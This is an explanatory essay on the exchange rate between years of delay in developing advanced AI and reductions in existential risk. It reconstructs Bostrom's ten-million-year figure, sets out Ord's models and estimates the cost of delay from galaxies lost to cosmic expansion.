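# How much existential risk reduction a year of AI delay must buy

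## What is traded: years of delay and points of risk

Advanced AI, meaning systems that match or surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, could bring very large benefits, but it could also cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Building it later may make the catastrophe less likely by giving researchers more time to learn how to build it safely, but it also postpones the benefits. Deciding whether to delay therefore requires an estimate of how much each year of waiting must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

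### Existential risk, survival and expected value

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, and existential risk is the chance of such an event. Human extinction in the coming century is the plainest example, but the definition also covers outcomes in which people survive. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives two examples in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). In one, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in very poor conditions. In the other, the survivors of a nuclear war or pandemic stay at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. In these cases, as in extinction, the total welfare of everyone who will ever live falls massively. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered within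 two centuries. Greaves also counts extinction only if it is premature, and not if it comes as late as physics allows, since humanity must end eventually.

The survival probability is the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, so an existential risk of 20% means a survival probability of 80%. Both are totals over the whole future, not yearly rates. The word "survival" is slightly misleading, because the 20% also includes outcomes in which humanity survives biologically, such as living forever under the regime in Greaves's example.

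Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-four chance of paying $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $25. We can calculate the expected value of the whole future in the same way, provided that its value can be added up. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents the future's value as a curve over time. The height of the curve at any moment is the value humanity is realising then, and the area under it is the value of the entire future. An existential catastrophe cuts the curve off or flattens it. A delay shifts the curve to the right, so humanity reaches each future height later.

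### Whose good counts

How bad a delay is depends on whose well-being counts. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being, no matter who has it or when they live. *Population ethics*, an introductory article, illustrates this with two worlds, one with 100 people at a well-being level of 10 and the other with 200 people at a level of 5. Both contain 1,000 units of well-being, so on the total view they are equally good. Adding a happy person therefore improves the world in the same way as making an existing person happier. Since civilisation might flourish for billions of years, nearly all the well-being at stake belongs to people who do not exist yet, and an existential catastrophe would prevent all of it.

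On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for how they affect particular people. If a couple could have a child who would lead a happy life, the child's happiness is a reason to have the child on the total view, but not on a person-affecting view. The couple's own wish for a child may still be a reason. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this position is that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". In discussions of AI timing, the view usually takes a narrower form. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) contrasts a person-affecting perspective, which covers the interests of people who exist now, with an impersonal one that extends to all possible future generations.

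The choice between the total view and a person-affecting view affects how bad both delay and extinction are. A delay in AI-driven medicine may mean that people now alive die before they can benefit from it, but on the total view those deaths are a very small part of an enormous sum. The total view naturally implies that premature extinction would be enormously bad, while Greaves notes that the implications of a person-affecting approach are less clear. Philosophers dispute both views. The standard objection to the total view is that it ranks a big enough population of lives barely worth living above any smaller population of excellent ones. The basic calculation uses the total view, so a separate one is needed for people alive today.

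### Points and percent, pauses and delays

A percentage point is an absolute change in a probability. When existential risk falls from 20% to 19%, it falls by one percentage point, or 5% in relative terms. A fall from 2% to 1% is also one point, but it halves the risk. A claim that a policy would cut a 20% risk "by 10%" could mean a fall to 10% or to 18%, and the first reduction is five times as large as the second. The gain in expected value depends on the number of points, because each point moves a probability of 0.01 from catastrophe to survival, whatever the initial risk.

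The time side of the trade has a similar ambiguity, between a pause and a delay. A pause is a deliberate halt in AI development or deployment. A delay is how much later advanced AI and its consequences arrive than they otherwise would. A pause can be much longer than the delay it causes. In late 2026, the AI company Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by six weeks while its other research continued. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A pause can also be shorter than the delay if companies have to repeat it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled a rule under which a company waits 60 days before using each new model in its own research. In their model, the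 repeated waits delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months. To judge what a pause gives up, one must therefore first estimate the delay it causes.

### The exchange rate and the break-even reduction

The exchange rate is the cut in existential risk that exactly makes up for one year of delay. Its inverse is the number of years of delay that a cut of one percentage point would make up for. If a year of delay is as bad as a tenth of a point of risk, then a one-point cut makes up for about ten years. The break-even reduction is the smallest cut in risk that makes up for a delay of a given length. For short delays, it is close to the yearly exchange rate multiplied by the number of years.

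An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose advanced AI, if it goes well, begins a good era that will end on a fixed date 1,000 years from now. Each year of that era is worth one unit. Years before the AI arrives are worth nothing, as is any future after an existential catastrophe. If people build the AI today, the existential risk is 20%.

Building AI today gives an 80% chance of 1,000 good years, an expected value of 800. If people wait ten years, only 990 good years remain. If waiting does nothing for safety, the expected value is 80% of 990, or 792, which is eight fewer good years than building today. If researchers use the ten years to reduce the risk from 20% to 19%, the expected value is 81% of 990, or about 802, so the delay is just worth it. If they reduce the risk only to 19.5%, the expected value is about 797, and building today is better. The two options have equal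 expected value when the risk after waiting is about 19.2%, so a ten-year delay must reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to break even. A one-year delay must reduce it by about 0.08 points. A reduction of one full point would justify a delay of a little over twelve years.

The answer depends on the starting risk, and here the difference between points and percent becomes important. The same ten-year delay has these break-even reductions:

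| Existential risk if built today | Break-even reduction, in percentage points | The same cut in relative terms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.81 | 4% |
| 2% | 0.99 | 49% |
| 1% | 1.00 | 100% |

The required risk reductions differ by no more than a factor of two when measured in percentage points. They are smallest where the starting risk is highest, because a delay shortens only the futures in which humanity survives, and those are less likely at a risk of 50%. The relative reductions differ far more. At a starting risk of 50%, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it removes a hundredth of the risk. At a starting risk of 1%, it would have to remove all of it, and below 1% no improvement in safety could justify the delay.

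These numbers all follow from assuming a 1,000-year era, in which each year of delay loses a thousandth of the future's expected value. The share lost per year of delay is the loss rate. If the era lasted a billion years, the loss rate and the break-even reduction would both be a million times smaller, but each year of waiting would still lose one good year. The entry on "astronomical waste" at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, compares delay with risk for the real universe. By its rough estimate, failing to put the universe's resources to good use for ten years may lose a billionth of all attainable value, which is a vast amount in absolute terms. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same ten years loses a thousandth of all attainable value in expectation, a million times as much.

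### Two simplifying assumptions

The basic calculation assumes, first, that delaying AI by one year postpones everything that follows by one year. Ord's sideways shift of the whole curve has the same form, and he offers it as an idealisation that captures part of what happens when progress comes earlier or later. Real delays might be less uniform. Medicine and space technology could keep improving without advanced AI, so some of the benefits might arrive less than a year late.

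The effect of a delay also depends on whether it moves the end of humanity's future. In the invented example the end date was fixed, as it might be if an outside event, such as the death of a star, ended that future. A year of delay then replaces one year at the level humanity would have reached at the end with one more year at today's level. But if the end comes from something humanity does, a delay might push it back by a year too, leaving the good era just as long. On the simplest version of Ord's model, such a delay is slightly beneficial as long as life at present is better than nothing, because it adds a year like this one.

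The second assumption is that an existential catastrophe leaves a future worth roughly nothing. This is close to true of extinction but less obviously true of other existential catastrophes, and one of the definitions that Greaves considers requires only the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. If a catastrophe typically left a tenth of the value intact, each point of risk avoided would gain only nine-tenths as much, and a delay would have to remove somewhat more risk to be worthwhile. A permanent tyranny full of misery could be worse than nothing, in which case a delay that prevented it would need to remove less risk. Greaves also describes a borderline case in which a non-sentient AI takes over and humanity dies out, but the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives. She holds that this need not be an existential catastrophe.

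### What a delay costs and what it buys

The break-even reduction is how much a year of delay must lower existential risk to make up for what the delay loses. Whether a particular pause achieves that reduction is a separate question that requires different evidence. The break-even figure depends on how long and how large the future could be, and on whose well-being counts. It also depends on the background hazard, the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than the delayed AI, because people who wait a year for AI also live through another year of those dangers.

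What a delay achieves depends on what people do with the time. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom treats waiting as an opportunity for further research on making AI safe, but he also warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". In the invented example, nobody made AI any safer during the ten-year delay, so its only effect was a loss of eight units. Even if far less had been lost, the delay would still not have been worthwhile, because it removed no risk. How much is lost in a year of delay and how much existential risk that year removes are therefore separate questions.

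## Bostrom's figure: one percentage point for ten million years

The ten-million-year figure comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which begins with an apparent reason to hurry. Stars are burning through fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support enormous numbers of happy people, so every year before humanity settles space means the loss of lives that could have been lived. The paper is about technological development in general, but the argument also applies to advanced AI if delaying AI by a year delays settlement by a year.

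### The lives lost each second

Bostrom counts lives in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Humanity could settle a much larger region, but another civilisation would be more likely to have reached part of it first. He assumes the supercluster contains about ten trillion (10^13) stars.

His main estimate concerns simulated people, whose minds run on computers. He supposes that a civilisation could get 10^42 computer operations per second from each star, and that a human brain performs at most about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 minds at once, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

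He also gives a more conservative estimate for readers who doubt that computers could host people. If ten billion biological humans lived around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would lose over 10^13 lives, more than a thousand times the present population of the Earth. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had estimated a much higher loss of at least 10^46 lives per century. Bostrom sets that figure aside because it assumes that people could put all the lost entropy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing.

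Bostrom counts lost lives as lost value by assuming that those lives would have been worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, because most people think that even present lives are usually worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions.

For a utilitarian, speed now looks more important than almost any other philanthropic cause, because settling space one second sooner would add 10^29 lives, or 10^13 on the conservative count.

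### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom then reverses this conclusion. A utilitarian wants to maximise the expected number of worthwhile lives, which depends on whether humanity ever settles space as well as when. An existential catastrophe would lose all of those future lives, whereas a delay loses only those that would have been lived during it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. He concludes that "the consideration of risk trumps the consideration of opportunity cost". For example, he says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

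Bostrom offers no calculation for the example beyond this comparison of timescales, so any derivation is a reconstruction. The simplest one assumes that a settled universe produces the same amount of value every year for a billion years. Ten million years is 1% of a billion, so a delay of that length loses 1% of the future. A percentage point of existential risk carries the same expected loss. On this reading, he wrote "over" ten million because galaxies last longer than a billion years.

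The number of lives per second affects how much is at stake, but the exchange rate depends only on how long the delay is compared with the future. Ten million years is 100,000 centuries, so at 10^38 lives per century, a delay of that length loses 10^43 lives. The full billion years would contain 10^45 lives, and 1% of that is also 10^43. With biological people, both sides come to 10^28.

In 2003, Bostrom held that standard utilitarians could replace the maxim of maximising expected utility with "Minimize existential risk!" In 2026, he described the same result more cautiously, saying it showed that even very long delays "can theoretically be impersonally optimal" if they lower existential risk. He left a new analysis from the impersonal perspective to future work.

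### The break-even formula

The reconstruction extends to a delay of any length. Let *s* be the survival probability if people build advanced AI without waiting, *L* the loss rate, *D* the delay in years, and *V* the value of the future if humanity survives and nobody delays. Building without waiting has an expected value of *sV*. A delay reduces the value of a surviving future to (1 − *LD*)*V*. If it also raises the survival probability by *r*, the expected value of waiting is (*s* + *r*)(1 − *LD*)*V*. Waiting is better when this is greater than *sV*, which requires

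*r* > *sLD* / (1 − *LD*).

When the delay is short compared with the future, *LD* is so small that the divisor is almost exactly 1. The break-even reduction is then approximately

*s* × *L* × *D*.

In the earlier example of a good era lasting 1,000 years, *s* was 0.8, *L* was 0.001 and *D* was 10. The formula gives 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points, and the exact answer is 0.81 percentage points. The value *V* cancels out, so the answer doesn't depend on how good the future would be.

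We can also solve the formula for *L*, the loss rate that Bostrom's figure implies. The risk reduction is 0.01 and the delay is 10 million years, so if survival is nearly certain, *L* is one in a billion per year. At a survival probability of 80% it is about 1.25 in a billion, and at 50% about two in a billion. These are upper limits, because Bostrom wrote "over 10 million years".

The EA Forum's entry on the subject, also called *Astronomical waste*, estimates a lower loss rate from the age of the universe. The universe is very roughly 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if natural processes were destroying its usable resources much faster than one part in 10 billion per year. The entry, which draws on a 2013 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, adds that the observed expansion of the universe and burning of its stars fit this estimate. At that rate, reducing existential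 risk by one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million years of delay. This reasoning gives only an order of magnitude, but it suggests that Bostrom's figure overstates the loss from delay.

If a pause delays advanced AI by ten years, with an annual loss rate of one in a billion and a survival probability of 80%, the break-even reduction in existential risk is 0.8 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000,000. This is eight in a billion, or 0.0000008 percentage points, so the pause is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk from 20% to anything below 19.9999992%. If it lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the gain would be 125,000 times the loss.

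Bostrom's claim that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing is a little too strong, because the threshold is tiny but not zero. A ten-year delay must lower the risk by eight in a billion to make up for the lost time, so lowering it by only one in a billion would not be enough. If humanity survived, a ten-year delay that did nothing for safety would lose more than 10^21 lives, even on his conservative count.

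### Ord's account of advancing progress

Ord sets out a more general way to compare delay with risk in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. He mostly discusses the opposite of a delay, an "advancement", in which humanity reaches every later stage of its development a little sooner. An advancement shifts the curve of value over time to the left without changing its shape.

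Suppose everything moves forward by one year while the date of humanity's end stays the same. Humanity skips a year at today's level of value and has room for one extra year at the end, at whatever level it has reached by then. All the stages in between still happen, only a year earlier, and they contribute as much as before. The value of the advancement is therefore about

(final value per year − present value per year) × years gained.

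A delay counts as a negative number of years gained. If a year is worth 1 unit today and 1,000 units at the end, a one-year delay loses 999 units, whether the future lasts a million years or a billion.

The formula is an approximation, and for advancements it requires value to change slowly both now and at the end. A delay adds time at the present level, so value has to be steady only in the final years. The formula can therefore be used for a delay to AI even though AI could transform the world within a few years.

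Reducing existential risk works differently, because its value depends on the whole future that survival makes possible. In Ord's example, raising humanity's chance of surviving a near-term risk from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125, a gain of 1.25%. If the future lasts twice as long at the same level of value, that 1.25% is worth twice as much, while the loss from a year's delay stays the same. This is why Bostrom's appeal to the lifespan of galaxies matters so much. With a billion good years ahead, a delay would have to last about 12 million years to cancel out the gain from that one percentage point.

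Ord's comparison is simple if humanity spends most of its future on a high plateau, so that the final level is close to the average and far above today's. An advancement is then better than a reduction in risk only if the fraction of humanity's lifespan it gains is larger than the fraction by which the survival probability rises. If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical species does, gaining a year would be worth about as much as raising the survival probability by a millionth of its present value. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. At a survival probability of 80%, that improvement is 0.00008 percentage points, which matches the break-even formula.

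Ord compares two projects that someone might choose between. In a pause, the safety work requires the delay, so how easy it is to advance progress by a year doesn't matter. Someone defending a one-year pause on the million-year assumption has to show that it would remove at least those 0.00008 points.

### Fixed and moving end dates

These results assume that humanity's end date is fixed. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord asks what happens if it moves. The timing of some possible endings, such as the death of the sun, an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, doesn't depend on human progress. Other endings would result from humanity's own development, since people might exhaust their resources, let their institutions decay, or invent a weapon that destroys them. If progress comes a year sooner, an ending of this second kind may too.

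If humanity's end date moves with progress, a one-year advancement removes a year at today's level and adds nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. A one-year delay gives humanity one more year like the present. In the example where a year is worth 1 unit today and 1,000 at the end, that delay loses 999 units if the end date is fixed and gains 1 unit if it moves.

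In the extreme case, a technology destroys humanity soon after its discovery, whenever that happens. If advanced AI were certain to do this, each year of delay would give humanity another year, even if nobody made AI any safer.

Nobody knows which kind of ending humanity faces, but a small chance of a fixed end date is enough to make delay a net loss in expectation. Let *p* be the probability that the date is fixed. A year's delay always adds one year at the present level of value, and with probability *p* it removes one at the final level. Delay is therefore a net loss whenever *p* times the value of a final year exceeds the value of a present year. In Ord's example, final years are ten times as good as present ones, so a 10% chance of a fixed date is enough to break even. In Bostrom's conservative scenario, 10^23 people would eventually live at once, compared with about eight billion now.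 If their lives were about as good as ours, a chance of one in ten trillion would be enough.

The expected loss from a delay still depends on *p*. When the future's final level is far above today's, a 50% chance of a fixed end halves both that loss and the break-even reduction. For the ten-year pause, the break-even reduction would fall from eight in a billion to four in a billion.

The difference matters less for Bostrom's own argument. Ord classes the advancement in that argument as temporary, meaning that it has its effect while humanity is growing to its full size and then fades. Settlers who set out a year earlier fill the galaxies earlier, but the stars still burn out at the same time. The gain therefore depends on the level humanity has reached when the effect fades, and not on the final date. This holds only if the good era ends because the stars burn out, rather than because of something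 humanity does.

Ord also describes a possibility between a fixed and a moving end, in which each stage of development carries its own yearly risk for as long as humanity remains there. A year's delay then adds another year of today's risk, so delay can be harmful even when every later danger is postponed by the same year.

### Aggregation, discounting and the plateau

Bostrom's argument requires value to be aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are also happy. He thinks this requirement can be relaxed, since the argument needs only some significant part of value to add up this way. Another part might be diversity, for example, which may increase more and more slowly as the population grows.

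Dropping the assumption that value is proportional to the number of people can even make the loss from delay smaller relative to the loss from extinction. If the value of the future grew only with the square root of the number of people who ever live, a delay that removed a thousandth of those people would remove only about one two-thousandth of the value. Early extinction would still remove nearly all of it, so the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify the delay would be half as large. The argument still requires that possible future people count. On the person-affecting version of utilitarianism that Bostrom also considers, speed regains much of its importance.

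The argument also assumes no time discounting, which would give future well-being less weight because it comes later. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly regard discounting as inappropriate, and says his claim about the size of the waste could survive some of it. The exchange rate is much more sensitive to discounting, since a constant discount of 1% a year would by itself produce a loss rate of about 1% a year.

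That leaves the long plateau. The table shows how much its length matters, assuming a survival probability of 80%, a fixed end date and the same value in every year of the plateau.

| Length of the plateau | Delay worth one percentage point | Break-even reduction for a ten-year delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 12 years | 0.81 |
| 1 million years | 12,000 years | 0.0008 |
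| 1 billion years | 12 million years | 0.0000008 |
| 10 billion years | 120 million years | 0.00000008 |

If humanity lasts only a million years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten thousand years instead of Bostrom's ten million. A ten-year pause would still need to reduce risk by just a thousandth of a percentage point or so. The required reduction becomes large only if the good era lasts no more than a few centuries or a few thousand years.

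The loss from delay also depends on how value changes over time. Ord suggests that value might grow with the cube of time as humanity spreads outwards in every direction. If that growth continued until the end, the final years would be worth four times the average, so a year's delay would lose four times as large a share of the future's value as it would if value stayed constant over the same period. With a billion years ahead, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would then offset about three million years of delay. The loss could be much larger if value had a very high but brief peak and a delay shortened humanity's time there.

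Exponential growth would overturn the argument. If value grew by 2% every year until the end, a one-year delay would lose about 2% of the future's value, however long the future lasted. At a survival probability of 80%, the delay would have to reduce risk by 1.6 percentage points to make up for that loss. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long. At 2% a year, it would double about every 35 years, or more than 28 million times in a billion years. Physical limits would stop it long before then.

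Bostrom's count of lives per second also treats the universe's resources as a flow, like sunlight, which is lost if nobody uses it at the time. Ord mentions that each place settlers reach might instead give them a fixed stock of matter and energy. They might even save most of it until much later, when they could use it more efficiently. A year's delay would then lose only what burned up or moved out of reach during that year. If the only loss is the galaxies that the expansion of space carries beyond reach, the loss rate falls to about one in five billion a year.

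## The cost of delay if only the most distant galaxies are lost

If delay loses only the galaxies that the expansion of space carries out of reach, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a much longer wait than Bostrom's ten million years. Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about three galaxies out of 20 billion are lost this way each year.

### Why galaxies move out of reach

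Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, which moves groups of galaxies apart. Gravity will keep the Milky Way close to the other 54 galaxies in its Local Group, but everything beyond the group is receding. In the standard model of cosmology, called ΛCDM, dark energy causes the acceleration. Dark energy is an unknown form of energy that, in this model, fills space at a constant density. The expansion gradually becomes exponential in the model, with distances between groups doubling every 12 billion years.

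Cosmologists often use comoving distance, which is ordinary distance divided by the amount that space has stretched since today. A galaxy 10 billion light years away now stays at a comoving distance of about 10 billion light years, however far it recedes. A light signal, by contrast, covers less comoving distance each year. Once space has stretched to twice its present scale, light needs two years to cross what is one light year on today's map. If *a*(*t*) is the scale of space at time *t*, with today's scale set to 1, the total comoving distance that light leaving now can ever cover is

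*R* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*),

added up from today into the infinite future. When space doubles in scale every 12 billion years, light covers half as much comoving distance in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. The total is therefore finite, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Ord calculates it as 16.5 billion light years, and *Cosmological horizons* (2025) gives almost the same figure, 16.59 billion with an uncertainty of 0.18 billion.

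Ord calls the sphere of this radius around the Earth the affectable universe, and cosmologists call its boundary the event horizon. The sphere includes some galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away, which are receding faster than light. A signal can still catch up with these galaxies because expanding space carries the signal along as well. Less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe are still within reach. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image of a small patch of sky, have already crossed the event horizon.

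### The loss rate

A signal sent next year misses the first year of the journey, so it can reach one light year less far. The radius of the affectable universe therefore shrinks by about one light year a year. Its volume is proportional to *R*³, and (*R* − 1)³ is very close to *R*³ − 3*R*², so the fraction lost each year is

3*R*² / *R*³ = 3/*R*.

With *R* at 16.5 billion, this is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. Galaxies are spread fairly evenly over such distances, so the same fraction of them goes out of reach. The loss of three galaxies a year is an average, because whole groups and clusters cross the boundary together.

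Ord gives these approximate losses for longer delays:

| Years of delay in setting out | Share of reachable galaxies that this puts out of reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.02% |
| 10 million | 0.2% |
| 100 million | 2% |
| 1 billion | 20% |
| 10 billion | 80% |
| 150 billion | 99.9999997% |

For about the first hundred million years, the loss is almost exactly proportional to the delay. After that, the reachable radius shrinks more slowly, because a year of travel through expanded space covers less than a light year of comoving distance. In 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group will still be reachable.

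### Why the fraction matters

Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. In *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord (2020) grants that such losses might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste". He replies that the fraction lost each year is tiny, and that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters."

The fraction matters because an existential catastrophe would lose all of these galaxies at once. Raising the survival probability by one percentage point saves 1% of 20 billion galaxies in expectation, or 200 million, while a year's delay loses three galaxies. As before, the comparison does not depend on how many people each galaxy could support.

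With a loss rate of one in 5 billion, a one-point reduction in existential risk is worth about 50 million years of delay if survival is nearly certain. Bostrom's figure on the same assumption is ten million. If the survival probability is 80%, the two figures become about 60 million and 12 million. Short delays have these break-even reductions at a survival probability of 80%:

| Delay | Break-even reduction, as a probability | In percentage points |
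|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 in a billion | 0.000000016 |
| 10 years | 1.6 in a billion | 0.00000016 |
| 100 years | 16 in a billion | 0.0000016 |

Each of these is a fifth of what the billion-year reconstruction of Bostrom's figure requires. In that reconstruction, a year of delay takes one of a billion good years from every galaxy. Here it removes only a thin shell of galaxies at the edge of the affectable universe, and the rest keep their full value even though settlers reach them a year later.

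Ord points out that even without reducing risk, a year's delay would make up for the galaxies lost if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or improved what civilisation achieved in each galaxy by the same fraction. For speed, an improvement of only one part in 16.5 billion would be enough, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, uses a version of this comparison against accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. It answers the complaint that delaying AI means losing "access to a new galaxy each year" by saying that "if we go extinct, we could lose the cosmos". The loss is closer to three galaxies a year, but the reply would hold even if it were three thousand.

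They conclude that developers should go slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example less than 0.001% per century. If lost galaxies were the only cost of waiting, even this standard would end the delay too soon, because removing a remaining risk of 0.001% would be worth about 50,000 years of delay. An argument for ending the delay sooner has to rely on some other cost of waiting.

### Stored matter and wasted starlight

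The 3/*R* formula assumes that a galaxy is worth the same if settlers arrive a year later. That is reasonable if its value lies in matter that will still be there, but less obvious if settlers live on starlight, because they lose whatever the stars emit before they arrive.

Ord argues that starlight is probably a minor part of a galaxy's resources. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their whole lives, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation able to exploit this would get far more energy from a star's matter than from its starlight, though it would face formidable engineering problems. About 98% of all matter may still be unusable because it is dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies.

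Ord's figures allow a rough estimate. The stars in the affectable universe give off about 4 × 10^46 watts. All the light they will ever emit carries at most about 3 × 10^64 joules, which is less than 0.001% of the energy contained in matter. A year's output is roughly one part in 25 billion of that light, or somewhat more. If settlers could use only light, adding this to the loss of the outermost galaxies would raise the yearly loss from one part in 5 billion to about one in 4 billion. If they could instead convert 2% of all matter to energy as efficiently as a black hole does, a year of starlight would be less than a trillionth of their supply.

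Waiting could even make the stored energy more useful. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years, a given amount of energy might support up to a trillion times as much computation as today. A civilisation of simulated people might then save its fuel for a colder era, and collecting that fuel a year later would make little difference to it. Ord treats the trillion-fold gain as an upper limit, because nobody knows whether hardware could work at such temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy.

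The loss is larger if each galaxy produces value at a steady rate and all of them stop on a common date. The total value then depends on how much space settlers occupy and for how long. If they occupy a sphere that grows at constant speed, its volume rises with the cube of time, so the total value accumulated rises with the fourth power. A year of delay loses 4/*R* of the total, where *R* is the distance in light years that settlers would cover before the end. If *R* is 16.5 billion, the loss is about one part in 4 billion.

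This result is sensitive to the end date. If everything stopped after a billion years, *R* would be at most a billion light years, and the loss rate would be four in a billion. This is the earlier case in which value grew with the cube of time and one percentage point was worth only three million years. But the smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and settlers travelling at the speed of light could reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 90% within 60 billion.

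### Galaxies that others claim first

Other civilisations, rather than the expansion of space, might limit humanity's reach. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, model a universe in which some civilisations spread in all directions at a constant speed. Each one takes every galaxy it reaches until it meets another civilisation's territory or the event horizon stops it. In this model, a civilisation that starts later loses galaxies to its neighbours as well as to the expansion of space.

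Suppose humanity and a rival both expand at close to the speed of light. If humanity leaves a year later, the meeting point on the straight line between their homes moves half a light year towards humanity. Elsewhere the border moves further. If rivals surround humanity and the border is typically *r* light years from home, each year of delay therefore loses humanity roughly 1.5/*r* to 3/*r* of its territory. With borders a billion light years away, that is 1.5 to 3 parts in a billion, several times Ord's rate and somewhat above Bostrom's.

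| What a year's delay loses | Loss rate | Delay worth one percentage point, at 80% survival |
|---|---|---|
| The outermost galaxies only | 1 in 5 billion | 60 million years |
| A flow of value that ends everywhere at once, with *R* at 16.5 billion light years | 1 in 4 billion | 50 million years |
| One year of a constant billion-year flow | 1 in 1 billion | 12 million years |
| Territory to rivals whose borders are a billion light years away | 1 in 700 million to 1 in 300 million | 4 to 8 million years |

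No one knows whether rivals are that close. Olson and Ord start by assuming that the number of human-like civilisations arising per billion years, in a cube a billion light years on each side, is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude from 10^−100 to 10^10. Over most of that range, humanity has the affectable universe to itself. But some approaches to anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about what people should infer from their own existence, favour hypotheses on which there are many observers like us, and this makes rivals more probable. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calls collisions with other civilisations "possible and even quite likely", depending on how persuasive one finds such reasoning.

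On the total view, the rivals' well-being counts as much as anyone's. If they settle a galaxy and live well, humanity's delay loses only the difference between what humans and the rivals would have made of it. Extinction would also lose less, because rivals could eventually settle much of the space that humanity left empty. If they could reach all of it, both losses would shrink by roughly the same proportion, and the exchange rate would hardly change.

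### Travel below the speed of light

No spacecraft can travel at the speed of light, so the region humanity could settle is smaller than the affectable universe. A civilisation that averages a fraction *F* of light speed can reach a distance of *FR*, and therefore *F*³ of the affectable universe's volume. At 10% of light speed, it can settle a thousandth of the galaxies.

The fraction of the volume lost stays the same, because a year's delay now takes *F* light years off a radius of *FR*, and 3*F*/(*FR*) is again 3/*R*. Slow travellers lose fewer galaxies each year, but from a smaller total. Ord finds that the percentages in his table are very similar for any speed between 2% and 100% of light speed, except in the last row.

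If ships travel at less than about 2% of the speed of light, the region they can reach is small enough for the local arrangement of galaxies to matter. At less than 0.2%, they could not escape the Milky Way's gravity by ordinary means. Humanity might then be confined to its own galaxy, which the expansion of space will never carry away, so this cost of delay would disappear.

Constant speed is an assumption. A coasting ship slows down relative to the galaxies around it as space expands, which can reduce its range by up to half. Settlers could avoid this by traveling in many shorter hops, building and launching new ships at each stop. Olson and Ord's model relies on such hops. The stops add little time because traveling between galaxies takes far longer than preparing the next launch.

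Their anthropic argument also gives a reason to expect slow travel. Fast civilisations would fill the universe early and leave fewer empty places where a species like ours could arise. If someone initially considers maximum speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed equally likely, the argument shifts the odds to 729 to 1 in favour of the slower speed. Many philosophers reject this kind of inference, but accepting it would have little effect on the exchange rate unless the speed fell below 2% of light speed.

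### Dark energy and the DESI results

*R* depends on the whole future of cosmic expansion, which nobody can observe. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. Dark energy of constant density has *w* = −1. If *w* stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and humanity's reach is still finite. If *w* stays above −1/3, there is no event horizon, and light sent today could eventually reach any galaxy. If *w* stays below −1, the expansion becomes fast enough to tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which is known as the Big Rip.

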